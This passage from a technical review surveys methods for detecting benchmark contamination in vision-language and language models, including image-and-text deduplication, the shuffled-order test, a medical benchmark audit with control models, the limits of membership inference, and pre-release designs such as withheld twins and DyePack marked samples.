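Apart from MM-Detect's survey, there are few results for models that the researchers didn't contaminate themselves. Park and colleagues tested four released models on RealWorldQA and its redrawn version:

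| Model | Original | Redrawn | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 52.7% | 68.9% | +16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7% | 69.9% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.4% | 71.6% | +3.2 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 64.1% | 64.8% | +0.7 |

They assume that these models are clean and take the gains as confirmation that the method doesn't raise false alarms. Only the developers can check that assumption for the closed models. If one of them had trained on RealWorldQA, its gain would mean that the method had missed the contamination.

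The two scores may not cover the same questions. For every model except GPT-4o, the original score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 765 but not out of 440, so it was probably computed on the full benchmark. The 440 questions left after filtering were easier for LLaVA, which scored 52.1% on them and 49.0% on the full set, but Qwen2-VL scored almost the same on both. If the 440 questions were also 3 points easier for InternVL-2.5, its small gain would become a drop of about 2 points, and the rule would flag it.

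## What do audits of whole benchmarks find, and which signals survive a control?

The tests described so far infer exposure from a model's behaviour. If the training data are available, an auditor can search them for the benchmark. Developers can search their own data, and outsiders can search the few training sets that are public. Searching for shared word sequences finds exact copies of text, but a multimodal item also has a picture, and the training data may contain either part without the other.

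### Searching for the picture and the text together

A match on only one part is misleading, as *20/20 Vision Language Models* explains. Training sets often reuse a picture with new questions, so removing every example that shares a picture with a benchmark would discard legitimate data. Text has the opposite problem. The question "What is the title of this chart?" fits thousands of unrelated charts. The developers therefore remove a training example only if its picture and its text both match, using two stages:

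1. An image encoder, DINOv2, converts every training and test picture into a vector. A training example goes on to the next stage if its picture has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with some test picture.
2. The software joins each test item's question and answer and lists every sequence of four consecutive words, or three if the text has fewer than ten words. It removes the training example if at least 80% of some test item's sequences appear in it.

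The road-sign item has the text "What is the speed limit on this road? B". Its nine words contain seven three-word sequences. A training example with the same photograph might have the text "What is the speed limit on this road? The sign on the right reads 35, so the answer is B." It would contain six of the seven sequences, or 86%, so the software would remove it. The measure divides by the test item's count because dividing by the training example's own 18 sequences would give only 33%, and a longer explanation would lower that further.

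A paraphrase, such as "How fast may one drive here? 35", would escape the search even with the same photograph.

The second stage compares the text with every test item, not just the one whose picture matched. This helps with benchmarks such as AI2D, where several questions share a picture. But the software can also remove an example whose picture matches one item and whose text matches another, which is stricter than the paper's definition of leakage. The developers accept some needless removals to miss fewer leaks.

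The thresholds also vary between benchmarks. For tasks whose text is too generic to help with matching, such as finding an object from a short phrase, the developers match only the images and require a similarity of at least 0.995.

The search removed 0.19% of the training examples because they overlapped with at least one of 62 test sets. For the base collection of about 10 million examples, that would be around 19,000, enough to affect benchmarks with a thousand items each. The developers acknowledge that the search can't find anything the language model learned during its own pretraining, and the same is true of the vision encoder.

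### The published order as evidence

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a contamination test for text-only models whose training data are secret. A benchmark usually comes as a file with its items in a fixed order. The items are exchangeable if every order was equally likely to be the published one. If so, a model that was not trained on the file should, on average, assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. A model trained on the file may assign the published order a higher probability because it has learned which item follows which.

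The tester joins all the items into one long text, computes its log-probability, and does the same for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

If 2 of 99 shuffles are more probable, p is 3/100, or 0.03. A clean model would produce a value this low 3% of the time. With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, so very strong evidence requires many more shuffles.

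Oren and colleagues therefore recommend a faster version. The tester cuts the file into consecutive blocks, shuffles the items within each block, and subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the original block. The tester then uses a t-test to check whether the mean difference is above zero. If four blocks gave differences of 1.2, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.5, the mean would be 1.0, the standard error 0.22 and the p-value about 0.01.

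To check the test, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The test detected none of the three sets that appeared once. For sets that appeared ten times or more, the p-value was always below one in ten billion. In further runs, the test detected some sets that appeared twice, and the researchers put the detection threshold at around four copies.

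They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. In 31 tests, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the items is equally likely, but this assumption often fails. MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, consists of 57 files. The test flagged 14 of them for GPT-2, which predates MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical papers. Neither model can have seen the files, so most of these flags probably reflect the order of the items. The researchers excluded the 14 files.

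*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in all but one of the 7-billion-parameter models it examined. One of the flagged benchmarks was XQuAD, which has several questions about each paragraph. If related questions sit next to each other, any competent model may assign a higher probability to the published order, so a result like this needs a control model that can't have seen the data.

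Even on an exchangeable benchmark, the test detects contamination only if the model was trained on the items in their original order. It therefore fails if the developer shuffled them, as Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DyePack*. It also fails after typical fine-tuning, which computes the loss only on the answers. This is a serious limitation for multimodal models, because complete items with their pictures are most likely to be added in the later stages of training.

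### An audit of medical benchmarks

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, by Xu, Wu and Ryu, is valuable mainly because it checks its detectors against control models. The audit covers three general models (InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B) and one chest X-ray model, CheXagent-8b. The benchmarks are PathVQA (6,719 questions), the English part of SLAKE (1,061) and VQA-RAD (451). The researchers also tested the models on 4,999 items from a public copy of OmniMedVQA, where they added a fifth model, MedGemma-4B.

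They used four detectors:

- **Near neighbours:** the share of test images with a very close match among 1.85 million figures from medical papers.
- **Order:** a version of Oren and colleagues' test, with 10,000 shuffles.
- **Relative familiarity:** an item's Min-K%++ score under one model, minus the median score of the other models.
- **Shared top items:** the overlap between two models' 25 highest-scoring items.

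The main controls were BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two general models from 2023 with no documented medical fine-tuning.

### Close matches that were different patients

The near-neighbour detector flagged 19.8% of SLAKE's images with one version of the SigLIP encoder and 4.2% with a larger version, but these were only 19 and 4 distinct images. The rates for VQA-RAD were 4.9% and 0.9%, so SLAKE's rate was four to five times as high with either encoder. The detector flagged none of 2,000 paintings and 2,000 ordinary photographs.

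Xu and colleagues then compared each of the 20 images that either encoder had flagged with its closest match by eye. In 19 pairs, the two scans showed the same body part from the same angle but came from different patients. The remaining pair might be a true duplicate.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference attacks often classify a non-member as a member if it closely resembles a true member.

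The similar images gave the models no clear advantage. The researchers compared the log-probability of the reference answers for the 247 questions about flagged images with that for the other 814, and the difference per token ranged from −0.22 to +0.27 across the four models.

### Two detectors that also flagged the control

On SLAKE, the relative-familiarity detector flagged CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision. Both scored more than 100 points above the median on 24% of the questions, and the threshold for a flag was 5%. The two models also had the same 25 highest-scoring questions, where the overlap expected by chance was less than one. An earlier draft of the paper presented this as a sign of shared training data.

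The researchers then added BLIP-2, which exceeded the limit on 20% of the questions and had the same top 25. They concluded that neither detector is reliable without an outside control.

The comparison group was the cause, because Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had extremely low scores on many questions with short, fixed answers, which made every other model seem unusually familiar with those questions. The largest difference fell from about 3,400 to 1,700 when BLIP-2 was added to the audit, which supports this explanation. When two of three comparison models have very low scores, the median is one of those low scores. Adding a fourth model with an ordinary score moves the median halfway between a low score and an ordinary one, which halves the difference.

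### What remains of the order signals

The table shows the p-values from the order test. A low value means that the published order scored higher than nearly all the shuffles.

| Model | SLAKE | PathVQA | VQA-RAD | OmniMedVQA copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3 | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.139 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0005 | 0.990 | 0.585 | 0.0001 |
| CheXagent | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.0001 |
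| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.443 | 0.0020 | 0.120 | 0.0008 |
| MedGemma | | | | 0.0028 |
| BLIP-2 (control) | 0.31 | 0.0016 | Not significant | 1.000 |
| InstructBLIP (control) | 0.97 | 1.000 | 0.91 | |

The PathVQA signal for LLaVA-OneVision did not survive the control, because BLIP-2 had a slightly lower p-value. The researchers attribute the signal to the benchmark's layout, which seems to group questions by source slide.

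They consider two other signals genuine. Qwen2.5-VL's result on SLAKE remains significant after its p-value is multiplied by 27, the number of tests in the audit (corrected p = 0.0135). On the OmniMedVQA copy, all five models had low p-values, but BLIP-2 did not.

These signals are also open to doubt. Xu and colleagues recompute their p-values from one saved log-likelihood per item, without rerunning the model. The log-likelihoods have the same sum in every order, so the test must respond to how easy and hard items are arranged in the file. Unlike the original test, it can't show that a model learned which item follows which.

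Two of the audit's results fit this reading. When the researchers sorted OmniMedVQA by answer length, the test flagged the same five models, although it is very unlikely that anyone trained them on the items in that order. BLIP-2's p-value of 1.000 is also strange for a clean control. It means that nearly every shuffle scored at least as high as the published order. If the benchmark were exchangeable, a clean model would produce a value that high only about once in 2,000 tests. The published order therefore seems to be related to difficulty for BLIP-2 as well, but in the opposite direction.

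The researchers also sorted the items by a hash of their identifiers, and the signals disappeared. But that order is effectively another random shuffle, so it would remove the signals whether they came from training or from the layout of the file.

The case against OmniMedVQA is therefore weaker than the audit suggests. The public copy also contains only a training split, which developers can legitimately train on. Qwen2.5-VL's result on SLAKE is more suggestive because the other models' values there were unremarkable. Repeating the test on joined items would show whether the model had learned the order.

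A control model can discredit a detector more easily than it can confirm one. If the detector flags a model that never trained on the benchmark, something other than training must be able to cause the signal. A control that isn't flagged is weaker evidence, because it may differ from the audited models in some other way. BLIP-2 is older and weaker than the audited models, so different questions may be hard for it. SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD were also public before its release, so the claim that it wasn't trained on them depends on the documentation of its training data.

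### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, make a more general objection. (They are a different team from the one behind Min-K%++.) To accuse a developer of training on an item x, one must show that the accusation would rarely be wrong. The relevant false-positive rate is

Pr(the test flags x, if the model was trained on the same data without x)

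The probability is taken over the randomness of training. Measuring it would require retraining the model many times without x, which an outsider can't do with a large commercial model.

Testers usually measure how often the test flags other items that they know are non-members. This is different from how often the test would flag a particular item across models not trained on it. Suppose that, by chance, models never trained on the road-sign item still give it a very low loss in half of all training runs, but always give other non-members a high loss. A test that flags low losses would have a measured false-positive rate of 0%, but its true rate for the road-sign item would be 50%. Averaging over many items should reduce this kind of chance error, but not error from a distribution shift.

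Zhang and colleagues consider several ways of choosing better non-members. Items published after the model's training cutoff usually differ from older ones, as VL-MIA's photographs do. Items from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but if the developer collected that source a year earlier, neither group was in the training data. Developers also sometimes add data after the official cutoff.

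Another idea is to compare a published text with unpublished alternatives, but publishing a text also changes the rest of the training data. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on the web without the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because many other pages mention Harry Potter.

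This last problem is less serious for a benchmark audit than for a copyright claim. If a model learned a test question from a forum post that quotes it, the developer may never have used the benchmark file, but the score is still suspect.

### Designs with a known false-positive rate

The solution is for the creator to make a random choice before publication. Suppose a benchmark's creator draws a code x at random from a set of N candidates and publishes only that one. Later, a tester ranks all the candidates by the model's loss and accuses the developer if x is among the k lowest. For a model that was not influenced by x, the false-positive rate is at most

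k / N

For any given model, at most k candidates can rank in the top k, and x was equally likely to be any of the candidates. With 1,000 candidates and a requirement that x rank in the top 10, the false positive rate is therefore at most 1%, however the developer trained the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where people are unlikely to read or quote it.

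The same reasoning supports several designs for benchmarks.

Oren and colleagues urge benchmark creators to shuffle their items before release and to say publicly that they did. Exchangeability then holds by design, because the published order was chosen at random from the candidate orders.

In a withheld-twin test, the benchmark's creator prepares pairs of similar items, such as two road photographs with the same question, and flips a coin to decide which item in each pair to publish and which to withhold. A model not trained on the published items should have a lower loss on the published item in about half of the pairs. If the published item has the lower loss in 62 of 100 pairs, the p-value is about 0.01.

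Detecting a small effect takes many pairs. If exposure raises the published twin's chance of having the lower loss to 55%, similar to the best AUCs on matched COCO photographs, a test at the 5% level needs about 600 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. The withheld twins also provide a clean score to compare with the public one. Training on a published twin may improve the model's score on the withheld one, which would make leakage harder to detect but would not lead to false accusations.

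**Marked samples.** Cheng and colleagues (not the team that tested for speakers in audio models) add samples that teach a model a distinctive habit. Their method, DyePack, has four steps:

1. The creator writes B short phrases, such as "Find the hidden gem!", and assigns each one a random answer letter.
2. The creator adds each phrase to a number of extra questions and gives the assigned letter as the reference answer, whether or not it is correct.
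3. After release, the tester finds the letter that a model chooses most often for the questions with each phrase.
4. The tester counts how many phrases produce their assigned letter.

With K answer options, a clean model matches each phrase with probability 1/K, even if it strongly prefers one letter, because the creator assigned the letters at random. The chance of at least τ matches is

Σ C(B, i) (1/K)^i (1 − 1/K)^(B−i), summed from i = τ to B

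where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. With eight phrases and ten options, seven or more matches have a probability of 0.000073%. For a picture benchmark with four options, six or more matches would have a probability of 0.4%.

Cheng and colleagues trained five text-only models for one pass on marked versions of two multiple-choice benchmarks. With eight phrases, every contaminated model matched at least seven and every clean model at most one. When they mixed 1,500 marked benchmark items with 5,200 other examples, the contaminated models matched five to eight. The method was less reliable on open-ended instructions, where Llama-2-7B matched only four of eight phrases. By the formula above, a clean model would match that many about 0.5% of the time (the paper gives 5.02%, apparently a misplaced decimal point).

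These experiments used fine-tuning on small datasets, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test much larger ones. A single copy in a huge pretraining set might not teach the model the habit. Developers can also find and delete the phrases, or replace the reference answers with another model's answers so that the suspect model never sees the assigned letters. DyePack limits false accusations but may therefore miss contamination.

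Creators can also watermark longer texts by slightly favouring a secret, randomly chosen set of words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected training on such text when it made up only 5% of the training text. Research on marking data continues, for example in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026).

None of these designs can be added to a benchmark after its release. For existing benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of evidence that needs no preparation. The model must reproduce long, distinctive text word for word, as ERNIE did with whole test questions.
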